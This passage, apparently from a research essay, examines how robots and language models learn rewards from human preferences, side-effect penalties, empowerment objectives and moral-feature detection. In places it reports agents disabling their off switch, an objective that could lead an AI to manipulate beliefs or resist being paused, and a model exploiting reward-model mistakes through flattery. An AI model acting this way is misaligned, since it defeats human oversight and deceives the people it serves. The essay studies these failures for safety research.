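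The 57 people in the analysis kept returning to the random region. Those whose goal was worth only 2 francs had a good reason to keep searching, and they searched for as long in later rounds as in earlier ones. But some people who had found the 4-franc goal also went back, although they knew there was no better prize. Being lost does not fully explain these returns, since 30 of the 57 could later draw the whole path to the goal. A model in which people seek novelty explained their choices better than models in which they seek surprise or information.

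People can therefore spend time on things that do not serve their goal, much as curious agents do. Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that their participants controlled the noise, so the task was more like switching channels than watching static. People in both experiments were also choosing their own actions rather than judging another agent's. Someone who would happily explore a random maze might still prefer a robot that delivers the tea without exploring.

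### Players' eyes and trained agents

*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared human and machine attention more directly, using six Atari games. The human data came from Atari-HEAD, a collection of expert players' eye movements. Players' eye movements are rushed and inaccurate at normal speed, so its games ran in a semi-frame-by-frame mode that gave players time to look.

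Agents get into situations that experts avoid, so Guo and colleagues trained a network to predict where an expert would look in any image. On test data, its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the players' real gaze. To see what an agent responded to, they made saliency maps by blurring parts of the image.

They then compared the two kinds of map on 100 images from each game. The average correlation was 0.17 before the agents were trained and 0.32 afterwards. Maps from agents trained from different random starting points had a correlation of 0.92 with one another. An agent's maps became more like the human maps as its score improved, with an average correlation of 0.81 between similarity and score during training.

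These agents learned from game scores, not from predicting the next frame, so the result shows that learning a goal can make a machine's attention more like a person's. This fits the view that importance depends on the goal. The agents' attention also depended on how much weight they gave to future rewards. In *Breakout*, an agent that gave them moderate weight responded mainly to the ball, as people do. One that valued distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones responded mainly to the number of lives left.

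Human-like attention didn't always lead to good decisions. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the agents' maps were more like the human ones than usual just before the agents lost a life. In one example, the agent responded to the ghost, as a person would, and then ran into it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the maps became less similar before a loss, and in one example the agent had failed to respond to an enemy.

Playing a game also differs from judging a clip. A player needs to know where the ball is going, but someone comparing two finished clips doesn't have to make the next move and may care more about how many lives each player lost. Players rarely looked at the display of lives, perhaps because they could remember the number. Gaze may still depend on the stakes. Kim and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which players took longer and moved their eyes more in states that could lead to a large reward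 or penalty.

### Learning the weights from people's choices

Kim and colleagues' own method, Preference Transformer, learns how much each step matters from people's choices and does not use a model of the dynamics. It replaces the return in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum:

$$G = \sum_{t} w_t\,\hat r_t$$

The reward r̂<sub>t</sub> can depend on everything in the clip up to step *t*, and the weight w<sub>t</sub> can depend on the whole clip. The weights come from an attention layer in which each step's reward serves as the value. Each w<sub>t</sub> is the average attention that step *t* receives from all the steps, and the weights add up to 1. Training adjusts the rewards and weights together until they predict people's choices well.

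Suppose clip A has rewards of 2, 2 and −4, the last for spilling the tea, while clip B has a reward of 0 at every step. Both have a return of 0, so the ordinary formula predicts people will choose each clip half the time. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, clip A's weighted return is −1.6, and the formula predicts people will choose it 17 percent of the time.

Kim and colleagues labelled the clips themselves and trained agents on the learned rewards. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal. The other tasks used simulated walking and hopping robots and a robot arm. The table shows average scores over eight runs. Its last row gives the scores of agents trained on the reward that came with each task.

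| Reward | AntMaze | Walking and hopping | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only, equal weights | 20.16 | 62.43 | 72.81 |
| Earlier steps included, equal weights | 24.29 | 70.98 | 68.69 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.35 | 83.72 | 74.66 |
| Reward supplied with the task | 58.79 | 84.37 | 78.56 |

The gain in AntMaze is large, but the weights may not explain all of it. The method in the second row also used earlier steps but relied on an older kind of neural network, so the transformer itself may have helped. When the agent learns its policy, Preference Transformer supplies only the rewards r̂<sub>t</sub>, so the weights can affect the agent's behaviour only through those rewards, which were learned alongside them.

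Kim and colleagues also claim that the weights capture critical events, and they support this with plots of example clips. The weight rose sharply when the robot turned right towards the goal in a successful clip, and it rose when the robot flipped over in a failed one. Both events are plausibly critical, but that does not show that they decided the raters' choices. Since r̂<sub>t</sub> can include information about earlier steps, a high weight on the flip may partly reflect whatever led to it.

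Both examples also fit the prediction-based view, because a turn or a flip changes what happens next. Some actions bother people but have little effect on what follows, such as entering a bedroom without knocking. A maze with one robot offers few chances to observe them. Running a world model on the same clips and comparing its attention with the learned weights would come close to the missing test, especially on tasks that include such actions.

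Kim and colleagues also found that the two methods with equal weights did much worse with human labels than with labels from a program that added up the task's reward. People and the program often disagreed, for instance because people noticed which way the robot was heading. Kim and colleagues conclude that tests with programmed labels can be misleading. This bears directly on Hindsight PRIOR, because Verma and Metcalf's main tests all used such labels.

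### Peaks, endings and regret

Kim and colleagues justify their weights partly by citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on how people evaluate past experiences. Kahneman and others found that people's overall rating of an experience depends mostly on its most intense moment and its end (the *peak-end rule*), and that its length has little effect (*duration neglect*). In one trial of a 1993 experiment, people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly warmer. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and some more.

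Summed reward cannot explain that choice if every second of pain has a negative reward. The same problem could arise with a robot that blocks a doorway. If the reward is −1 for each second the doorway is blocked, blocking it for 15 seconds should be much worse than blocking it for 2. But a rater who judges each clip by its peak and its end would give both the same rating if the doorway is clear at the end of both.

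The moments that matter under the peak-end rule need not be predictively salient. The peak is the most intense moment of pleasure or pain, and people can anticipate a painful moment. The end of a clip is often just where the software cut the recording. A world model's forecast may also depend mostly on the last step, but only because the latest state is nearly enough to predict the next one. A person and a model could therefore both weight that step heavily for unrelated reasons.

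Kahneman's findings mainly concern people's own experiences, which often last for minutes. The effects may be weaker in raters who watch a robot for two seconds, because they feel none of the discomfort and have less to remember.

Regret, which Knox and colleagues found to predict choices better than summed reward, gives prediction a clearer role. In a world without randomness, the regret of a segment is

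$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

where R is the segment's return and V* is the most reward that an agent could still earn from a given state. Suppose the best possible delivery from the hall is worth 3. In the first clip, the robot turns into the wrong corridor and the recording stops. Its return is 0, but the best it can still earn is 2, so its regret is 1. In the second clip, the robot starts somewhere else and has to squeeze past a chair, at a cost of 1, before it can make a delivery worth 3. The best total from its starting point was 2, which it can still achieve, so its regret is 0. Summed reward favours the first clip, whereas regret favours the second.

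A rater who judges by regret has to predict what could happen after the clip and know which outcomes would be good. If both corridors led to the bedroom equally quickly, turning left instead of right would change the next several camera images without causing any regret. Entering without knocking could cause regret while barely changing the images, so predictive influence alone would not identify the steps that such a rater objects to.

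### Would raters stand by what caught their attention?

A method could identify exactly which moments decided a rater's choice and still learn something the rater would reject on reflection. The person who ignored how long the robot blocked the doorway may care a lot about the delay when waiting behind the robot with a heavy tray. If so, the rating reflects how the person watched the clip more than what they want from the robot.

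Giving people more time may help, since where people looked first mattered only under time pressure in Teoh and colleagues' generosity experiment. Expertise may help too, and Kim and colleagues chose to label the clips themselves partly because crowdsourced labels can be noisy. But robotics experts may be good at seeing whether a robot is making progress and still not know what a particular household would mind.

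Researchers could test this by letting raters rewatch a clip at their own pace, telling them how long each part lasted, and asking whether they want to change their answer. If they keep it, the moments that first caught their attention are more likely to be normatively relevant. If they change it, a world model whose attention matched their first reaction would have reproduced a mistake.

Reflection can also go wrong, as Tolstoy's did before he saw an execution. When a rater's two answers differ, someone still has to find out why before deciding which one to base the reward on.

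## How much of what people value leaves a trace in the dynamics?

Many of the things people mind most show up clearly in a model of what can happen next. If the delivery robot knocks a vase off the hall table and breaks it, every future with that vase intact becomes impossible. Possibilities are also lost when someone dies, which is far more serious, and in smaller ways when a machine deletes a file or wedges a trolley where nobody can get it out. People rarely want to lose possibilities for nothing, so a model with no information about human values could help prevent much harm by tracking what has become impossible.

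Surprisal and predictive influence depend on what a model expects, so they can miss a loss of options, which depends on what someone could do if they tried. If a robot broke a vase at the same time every week, the breakages would soon be easy to predict, but each one would still be a permanent loss. Research on options is the best evidence that the dynamics contain information about what people value, but it gives little direct support to methods that use attention or surprise.

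### Counting what has become impossible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted agents to avoid needless damage without a list of everything they must not break. Their measure, *relative reachability*, compares the agent's current state s with a baseline state s′, such as the one that would have come about if the agent had done nothing. R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to another state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, falls with the number of steps, and is 0 if x is out of reach. The penalty is the average loss over all states:

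$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{S}}\max\left(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\right)$$

The agent subtracts this penalty, multiplied by a constant, from its reward for the task.

Suppose the hall has three vases, each either intact or broken, which makes eight arrangements. Ignoring the number of steps, the agent can reach all eight while the vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts four arrangements out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking all three puts seven out, for a penalty of 0.875. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline. It gave the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase had no reason to spare the others.

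Krakovna and colleagues tested this in small gridworlds, where an agent moves one square at a time. In one of them, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the right. The older measure penalised both routes equally, because even after pushing the box right, the agent ends up on the wrong side of it, so agents with that penalty took the shorter route. Relative reachability penalised the corner route more, because a box in the corner rules out many more states, and agents with this penalty took the longer route.

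The choice of baseline mattered as much as the choice of measure. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, it rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to break. Both problems went away when Krakovna and colleagues compared each action with doing nothing at that moment. With this baseline, the agent is penalized for the changes it causes but not for the customer's meal. But doing nothing can also cause harm. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car will crash and the coffee in it will spill anyway, so an agent at the wheel would not be penalized for spilling the coffee.

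Counting states also leaves out how much people value them. If the hall has one vase, intact or broken, and a curtain with eight positions, there are 16 possible arrangements. Jamming the curtain puts 14 of them out of reach, while breaking the vase puts only 8 out of reach, so the robot would break the vase rather than jam the curtain, even if the vase were an heirloom.

### Keeping other goals within reach

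*Attainable utility preservation*, the method of Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measures options by goals instead of states. The designers give the agent some auxiliary rewards that have nothing to do with its task, and the agent learns how much of each it could still earn. If Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the most it could earn from the i-th auxiliary reward after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing, then

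$$\text{penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

The agent divides this by the total it could earn after doing nothing, multiplies the result by a constant λ, and subtracts that from its reward. Suppose the auxiliary goals are arranging flowers and stacking cups, each worth 10 if the robot does nothing now. Breaking the vase lowers the value of arranging flowers to 2. The loss is 8 out of 20, or 0.4. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, breaking the vase reduces the robot's reward by about 0.27. If reaching the bedroom is worth 1, the robot will accept a modest detour to save the vase.

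The formula penalizes gains as well as losses, which matters when the agent has an off switch. An agent that disables the switch can earn more of every auxiliary reward than one that lets itself be turned off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage disabling it. In five gridworlds, an ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. The full version of Turner and colleagues' method avoided all three and also passed two tests for perverse incentives. Relative reachability, with its original baseline and a penalty only for losses, failed two of the five tests. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used their design choices, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether states or goals are the better unit.

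Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to protect the crate in these tests. The agent would have needed an enormous number if the ability to reach one goal had nothing to do with the ability to reach another. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then moved to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where a single random reward led the agent to avoid many side effects and still finish its task. These results are good evidence that many kinds of damage are bad for almost any goal, including goals the designers forgot to mention.

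Somebody still has to choose λ, which sets how much damage is acceptable for completing a task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This removes some guesswork, but the definition of "undesirable" still has to come from outside the dynamics.

### Whose options?

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. Often this helps people too, since a broken vase is useless to everybody. But suppose a robot locks a bedroom door from the outside while someone is asleep inside. The sleeper loses nearly all of their options, but the robot's hardly change because it can unlock the door at any time.

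More recent work measures people's options directly. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives an AI system the objective of increasing a combined measure of what people can achieve. Its results suggest that such a system would manage resources fairly and sustainably. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) considers requiring a robot to keep this combined power from falling in the long run. It also suggests that the robot should plan as if it might break down at any step, so that people don't depend on it too much.

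A combined measure can rise while one person's share falls. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied assistants that help one user while a bystander shares the space. In the delivery robot's house, such an assistant might clear a path for one resident by stacking chairs in front of another's door. They generated many gridworlds and found that the assistant reduced the bystander's power in 27 to 96 percent of them. The rate depended strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities, not just on the layout. A model of the dynamics can detect this harm only if someone has decided that the bystander's options count.

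Increasing people's options can also conflict with other things they value. The 2025 objective may lead a system to manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to be paused when this increases total human power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization* leaves open whether such effects are undesirable. Many people would object to a robot that lied to them to increase their options, but the objective has no term for that objection.

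### Working backwards from effort

If you walked into a room and found an elaborate house of cards on the table, you would step carefully, though nobody has told you to and you may never have seen one before. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, use this example to explain how a machine could learn values from a single look at the world. Somebody must have spent a long time building the house of cards, and people seldom do that for something they don't care about.

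Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm, *reward learning by simulating the past*. For each candidate reward, the algorithm works out how likely the present state would be if someone with that reward had been living there:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau\ \text{ending in}\ s_0}p(\tau\mid\theta)$$

Here s<sub>0</sub> is the present state, θ is the candidate reward, and the sum runs over every possible past τ that leads to s<sub>0</sub>. The algorithm picks the θ that makes the present state most likely. Suppose a resident who didn't care about a vase would have a one in ten chance of knocking it over each day. Its chance of surviving 30 days would be 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4 percent. With a careful resident it would almost certainly survive, so an intact vase is about 24 times as likely if the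 resident cares about it. If the vase stands in a corner where the resident never goes, it survives whether or not the resident cares about it, and the robot learns nothing from finding it intact.

The method uses a model of the dynamics in a way that attention weights do not, since it separates what people had to work for from what would have happened anyway. It also assumes that people mostly act in line with what they want. That is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. Shah and colleagues compared it with relative reachability in several gridworlds:

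| What the robot should do | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|
| Walk round a vase on the way to a door | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid stepping on a moving toy train | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Keep harvesting apples, with no reward specified | Fails | Succeeds |
| Put a battery in the train, with no reward for doing so | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that the resident never came near | Succeeds | Fails |

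In the battery test, relative reachability penalises using up a battery because that is irreversible, just as it penalises breaking a vase. The other method starts from a world where one battery is gone and the train is running, and infers that the resident probably wanted the train to run. In the last test, this method failed because it relies on evidence about people, but it no longer failed when the robot was unsure where the resident had started and so considered more possible pasts.

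These tests gave the algorithm exact dynamics and a handmade list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both the exhaustive list of pasts and the handmade features with learned models, and used simulated robots. From one snapshot of a two-legged cheetah balancing on its front leg, the method taught the cheetah to balance and hop slowly forward, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. A simpler method that only rewarded states resembling the snapshot did far worse.

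The simpler method did better at running, however. Given a snapshot of a cheetah running backwards, it earned 12,443 points, compared with 5,730 for the full method and 13,361 for an agent trained on the true reward. The snapshots include the speed of every joint, so a single one is almost enough to show that the cheetah is running. Reasoning about the past seems to help most with states that are hard to reach by accident, as the house of cards suggests.

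Effort is an imperfect sign of value. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that inferred he wanted the mess would not be helping him. Shah and colleagues note that people want oxygen in the air but did nothing to put it there. In a shared house, the present state also reflects who had the power to shape it. A spotless kitchen shows that somebody cared about clean floors, but not whether they paid the cleaner properly.

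### Wrongs that leave every option open

Suppose the robot reads a resident's diary and puts it back. The diary is intact and every state that was reachable before is still reachable, so relative reachability gives a penalty of about zero. The penalty is also close to zero if the robot lends one resident's bicycle to another and returns it by evening, although the owner may be furious. A comforting lie can leave everyone's options unchanged, and so can washing a sedated patient who had refused, as in the earlier pairs of scenes that look alike but differ morally.

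What people value sometimes leaves a trace in the dynamics. Locking a diary takes effort, so a method that simulates the past could infer from the lock that the owner wants privacy. If the world model tracks what people know, it can also represent a robot's disclosure of the diary's contents as irreversible, since nobody can make the listener forget. But many people leave their diaries unlocked because they trust the rest of the household. The effort-based method then has no evidence that they want privacy, and a model that tracks only rooms and objects would miss the disclosure.

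### Missing from the state, or present with little weight

A learned reward can miss something people care about for two reasons that need different remedies. For example, raters want a robot to open letters and read them aloud when the recipient has asked for it, but object when the recipient hasn't.

In the first case, the state that the reward model receives contains the position of the letter but no record of any request. Requested and intrusive readings therefore produce the same state, and any reward over those states must score them equally. Suppose the recipient had asked for the letter to be read in 70 percent of the clips, and raters always judge accordingly, so they prefer opening the letter to leaving it alone 70 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives opening an advantage of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The robot will open every letter, including the private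 ones, and more labels would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise.

The remedy here is to record the missing fact. The robot could log requests, or ask before it opens anything. A designer could also add a symbol for "the recipient asked", much as Verma and Metcalf did for the squares of their grid. For some facts, asking is better than recording, because a microphone that can establish consent in the bedroom also picks up everything else there.

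In the second case, the state contains the request, but the reward gives it little weight. This could easily happen if the robot opens every letter anyway, because the request then has no influence on the forecast, just as the patient's answer has none when carers wash everyone regardless. More labels do help with this failure, especially comparisons between clips that differ only in the request. Krakovna and colleagues similarly suggest weighting the states in their sum and learning the weights from human feedback. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes how Saisubramanian and colleagues learn a penalty for side effects from feedback. A designer can also reduce the influence of the importance weights so that a few labels can override them.

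A probe like the one used on DreamerV3 could show which failure has occurred. If a small classifier can read the request from the world model's internal state, the information is there but the learned reward isn't using it. If the classifier fails on the internal state but succeeds on the raw recording, the encoder has discarded that information, as encoders do when they use their capacity to represent backgrounds. The encoder then needs retraining, and new sensors would be a waste of money. If the classifier fails on both, the recording probably never contained the information.

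Learned features can miss even simple things. When Lindner and colleagues revisited the gridworld with the vase, they went back to handmade features because the two doors were just locations on the grid. Nothing about those squares would have led a model trained without labels to distinguish them from the others.

Text games provided early examples of the second failure. *Jiminy Cricket*, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021, consists of 25 text adventures with notes on which actions are good or bad and for whom. *MACHIAVELLI*, from Pan and colleagues in 2023, has 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than half a million scenes, in which language models labelled harms such as deception. Both projects added labels because a game's score can fail to reflect harm at all. The text may explicitly describe the player robbing someone while the score stays the same or goes up.

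### Recognising moral features from their meaning

Those labels came from what the words meant, which suggests that a designer could use a language model, instead of a model of the dynamics, to find morally important moments. The designer would give the language model a description of the clip and have it list what matters. Language models also learn by prediction, but they learn from human writing.

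There is evidence that language models learn moral categories before any training in how to behave. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 models for five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The models distinguished these internally in ways that matched human judgements, and did so before that training. Pushing a model's internal state towards one of the five shifted its moral judgements in predictable ways, so the categories affect what the model produces.

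A model needs to have the categories and also detect when they apply. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested this in six language models from 2024 and early 2025. The models and a group of ordinary people read short moral scenarios, listed the features that mattered, and divided 100 points among those features. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the comparisons into scores, with the human answers set at zero.

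The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published datasets. Four of the six models beat the human answers at identifying morally important features. GPT-4o had the highest score, 0.33, meaning raters would choose its answer over the human one about 58 percent of the time. The second experiment used 12 new scenarios with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. No model did significantly better than the human answers on these, and three did significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 0.14 to −0.35, meaning raters would choose its answer about 41 percent of the time. It also did worse at weighting the features.

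This reversal is a reason to be cautious about tests with tidy scenarios, but irrelevant detail may not be its only cause. The scenarios were new to the models, a different group of raters judged them, and the style of the answers may have affected the ratings. The human baseline also overstated typical human performance, because the researchers had picked the best of several human answers to each scenario. The second experiment added professional philosophers, who did no better than the other people.

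Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) got a more hopeful result in a larger study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They built MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 generated scenarios, and asked eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of each. They then repeated the request after adding an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or somebody else's chat history. A model that identifies the morally relevant features should give much the same list each time.

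To compare two lists, the researchers converted each feature into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, matched it with the closest feature in the other list, and averaged the similarities. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but their meaning stayed fairly stable, with average similarities between 0.80 and 0.86 for the eight models. Lists from unrelated scenarios scored between 0.57 and 0.69. A model with only half a billion parameters fell to about that level in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least large failures.

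Average similarity may miss small changes. Suppose a model lists ten features of the clean scenario and keeps nine of them after noise is added, with a similarity of 0.85 each. The tenth feature was that the patient had refused, and its closest match in the new list scores only 0.6. The average is still 0.825, well within the range for good models, even though the model has lost the one fact that decides the case. Kilov and colleagues also note that a model giving the same generic list every time would look perfectly stable.

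### Why the tests disagree

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, found much less stability. They collected 60 distractors, 30 short texts and 30 images, such as a story about a foul smell or a picture of rubbish. They put these before moral questions and measured how much the probabilities of a model's answers changed. On one set of everyday situations, unpleasant stories raised the probability that Gemma-3-4B would call an action wrong by 48 percentage points. On another set, where one of two options was clearly better, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the better option by about 30 points.

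Part of the second effect came from adding any text at all, since unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the better option by at most 9 points more than neutral stories did. Gemma's shift was just as large when compared with neutral stories, so the unpleasantness itself seems to have mattered for that model. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

MORPH-1K reused the text distractors from this study, so the different results could come from the choice of models but not from the choice of distractors. Shaw and colleagues mostly tested models with three or four billion parameters, and effects were consistently smaller for GPT-4.1, the one large commercial model they included. MORPH-1K tested much stronger models and had them reason at length before answering.

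MORPH-1K measured which features a model names, while Shaw and colleagues measured the model's verdict. A model could name the same features before and after reading a story about a foul smell and still reach a different verdict, because the story changed how much each feature counted. This would be another example of the second failure, in which the fact is present but its weight is unstable. Running both tests on the same models would show whether this happens.

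The contrast with the 2025 study probably has more to do with the scenarios. Kilov and colleagues removed morally loaded words for that study's second experiment, but for MORPH-1K they preferred scenarios with strong moral vocabulary, to get the clearest examples of each concern. A theft is easier to find among irrelevant details when the text contains the word "stole".

A robot's recordings contain no such words, so something has to supply them before a language model can judge what happened. In the umbrella example, saying that the guest "took" it can hide a wrong, while saying that the guest "stole" it assumes a fact about ownership that the camera may never have captured.

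A language model could still help by flagging the missing fact. In the first experiment of 2025, four of the six models did better than people at naming further information relevant to the judgement. Gemini 1.5 Flash also did so in the second, although it was worse than people at finding the important features. For the umbrella, the useful output would be a question about whose it is, which the robot could then ask the guest.

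## What a wrong guess about importance does to a learned reward

If a method wrongly treats the moment when the delivery robot reads a private letter as unimportant, the harm depends on how the method uses importance. Some methods use it only to divide a finished score among the steps that produced it, so the error mostly affects how well training goes. Hindsight PRIOR uses importance to train the reward function itself, so a wrong guess can change which behaviour the robot learns to prefer.

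### Spreading a score that is already fixed

Developers of language models often fit a *reward model* to people's choices between answers, freeze it, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model gives each finished answer a single score. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) spreads that score over the answer's tokens with a method called Attention Based Credit. The method takes the attention weights from the reward model's last layer, averages them over its heads, and rescales them to add up to 1 over the answer's tokens. Each token's reward is its weight times the score. These weights come from the model that scores the answer, whereas Hindsight PRIOR takes its weights from a model that predicts what happens next.

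Suppose a five-token answer has a score of 4 and weights of 0.35, 0.20, 0.02, 0.13 and 0.30. The tokens earn 1.4, 0.8, 0.08, 0.52 and 1.2, which add up to 4. Any other weights that sum to 1 would give the same total, because

$$\sum_t \alpha_t\, r = r\sum_t \alpha_t = r$$

A competing answer with a score of 6 therefore still ranks higher, however badly the weights divide the credit. If every finished answer has the same total as before, every policy has the same expected return, so the best policy doesn't change.

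Chan and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different argument, which has a gap. They argue that their method is a case of potential shaping, which adds to each step the change in some function Φ of the current state. Their Φ is the part of the final score credited to the tokens so far. But Φ may depend only on the unfinished answer, and the final score depends on how the answer ends, so they use the score of the answer that the current language model would go on to write. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable token, there is only one such answer. For sampled text, they suggest taking an average.

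The proof holds along the path the model already follows, but it fails when training tries a token the model would not have picked. Those are the tokens training has to evaluate. Suppose the model has written "The film was" and would finish with "dull", for a score of 2, but training tries "moving" instead, for a score of 8. If the last word has half the weight in both versions, Φ is 0.5 × 2 = 1 before the word and 8 after it. Potential shaping would give the word a reward of 7, the difference, but Attention Based Credit gives it 0.5 × 8 = 4.

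The argument from totals has no such gap, and it also works for sampled answers as long as later rewards count as much as earlier ones, which they do in this method. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) relies on a similar result from earlier work on return redistribution, which allows a step's reward to depend on more than the current state. If the token rewards are added to the original score, every total doubles, so the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model counts for half as much by comparison. Chan and colleagues often avoid this by mixing the token rewards with the original score so that the total stays constant.

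Wrong weights can still make learning slower or less stable. The table gives the average reward during training in Chan and colleagues' experiments.

| Task | Whole score at the end | Equal shares | Shares by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

Weighting the reward by attention clearly helped with film reviews, where spreading it equally across tokens did worse than not spreading it. In dialogue, equal spreading alone produced 0.66 of the 0.77 points gained, so most of the benefit came from rewarding the model sooner rather than from knowing which tokens mattered. Li and colleagues found that Attention Based Credit did worse on a question-answering task than ordinary training with the whole score at the end. They suspect that the attention weights misrepresented what the reward model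 had based its score on.

Spreading the score also does not correct the reward model's mistakes. If the model gives 6 to a flattering answer and 4 to an honest one, the flattering answer still scores higher, whatever the weights. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that better optimisation could make a language model exploit such mistakes more. They saw no sign of this in their experiments but had not explored it fully.

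### When the guess trains the reward

Hindsight PRIOR does the same multiplication, but it uses the results as targets for the reward function. The function then gives a step the same reward wherever that step occurs, including in behaviour that nobody has judged. Suppose a clip shows the robot delivering the post, with these true rewards and attention weights:

| Step | True reward | Attention weight | Target |
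|---|---|---|---|
| Collects the post | 2 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| Sorts it | 1 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| Reads a private letter | −2 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Carries the post upstairs | 1 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Hands it over | 2 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The low weight on the letter is plausible for a predictive model, because the robot carries the post upstairs whether or not it has read anything. The attention loss pushes the reward function away from the true rewards even if it has learned all of them. The loss is 1.12 for the true rewards and 0 for the targets, and the letter accounts for 77 percent of the 1.12.

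Even a reward as small as 0.08 can change what a policy does. If skipping the letter earns 0, the robot gets more reward by reading it. Reading 18 private letters would earn 1.44, slightly more than collecting the post, although by the household's standards the total would be −36.

The mistake does not come from this particular set of weights. Each target is a weight times the predicted return, and attention weights cannot be negative:

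$$\text{target}_t = \alpha_t\,\hat G, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0$$

Every target therefore has the same sign as the total, or is zero. If the robot drops a tray and then helps to clean up, and the clip is bad overall, the cleaning gets a penalty too. More faithful attention would not solve this. The letter would get at best a weight of 0 and a target of 0, because a target of −2 would need a weight of −0.5.

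The sign of the total is partly arbitrary. When two clips have the same number of steps, subtracting 1 from the reward for every step lowers both returns equally, so the predicted preference is unchanged and the reward fits the labels equally well. But the return of the clip in the table falls from 4 to −1, and the targets become −0.35, −0.20, −0.02, −0.13 and −0.30. Reading the letter goes from having the lowest of the five targets to having the highest.

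Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the token rewards in their method also share the sign of the total. The fixed totals limit the harm, because an answer with one bad phrase still scores lower than the same answer without it, so the language model can learn to leave the phrase out. In Hindsight PRIOR, that correction has to come from the labels.

### When labels can correct the guess

Suppose a rater compares the letter clip with a second clip that is identical except for a harmless third step worth 0. The second clip's return is 6, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters will prefer it 88 percent of the time. The reward function gives the four shared steps the same reward in both clips, so those rewards cancel out. Only the third step can explain the preference, so the labels push the reward for reading the letter down towards −2, while the attention loss pushes it up towards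 a small positive number.

To see where it settles, hold the other rewards at their true values and call the reward for reading *x*. The two pushes balance when

$$0.88-\frac{1}{1+e^{x}} = \frac{2\lambda}{5}\bigl(0.02\,(6+x)-x\bigr)$$

The left side is the push from the labels, and the right side is the push from the attention loss, with the target held fixed at each update. λ is the weight of the attention loss.

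| λ | Learned reward for reading the letter | Predicted preference for the harmless clip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | 88% |
| 0.1 | −1.50 | 82% |
| 1 | −0.52 | 63% |
| 5 | −0.06 | 52% |
| 20 | 0.07 | 48% |

When λ is above about 8, the robot earns a reward for reading private letters, even though the labels show that people mind this. Verma and Metcalf chose λ to put the two losses on the same scale, so the λ values in this table do not correspond to theirs.

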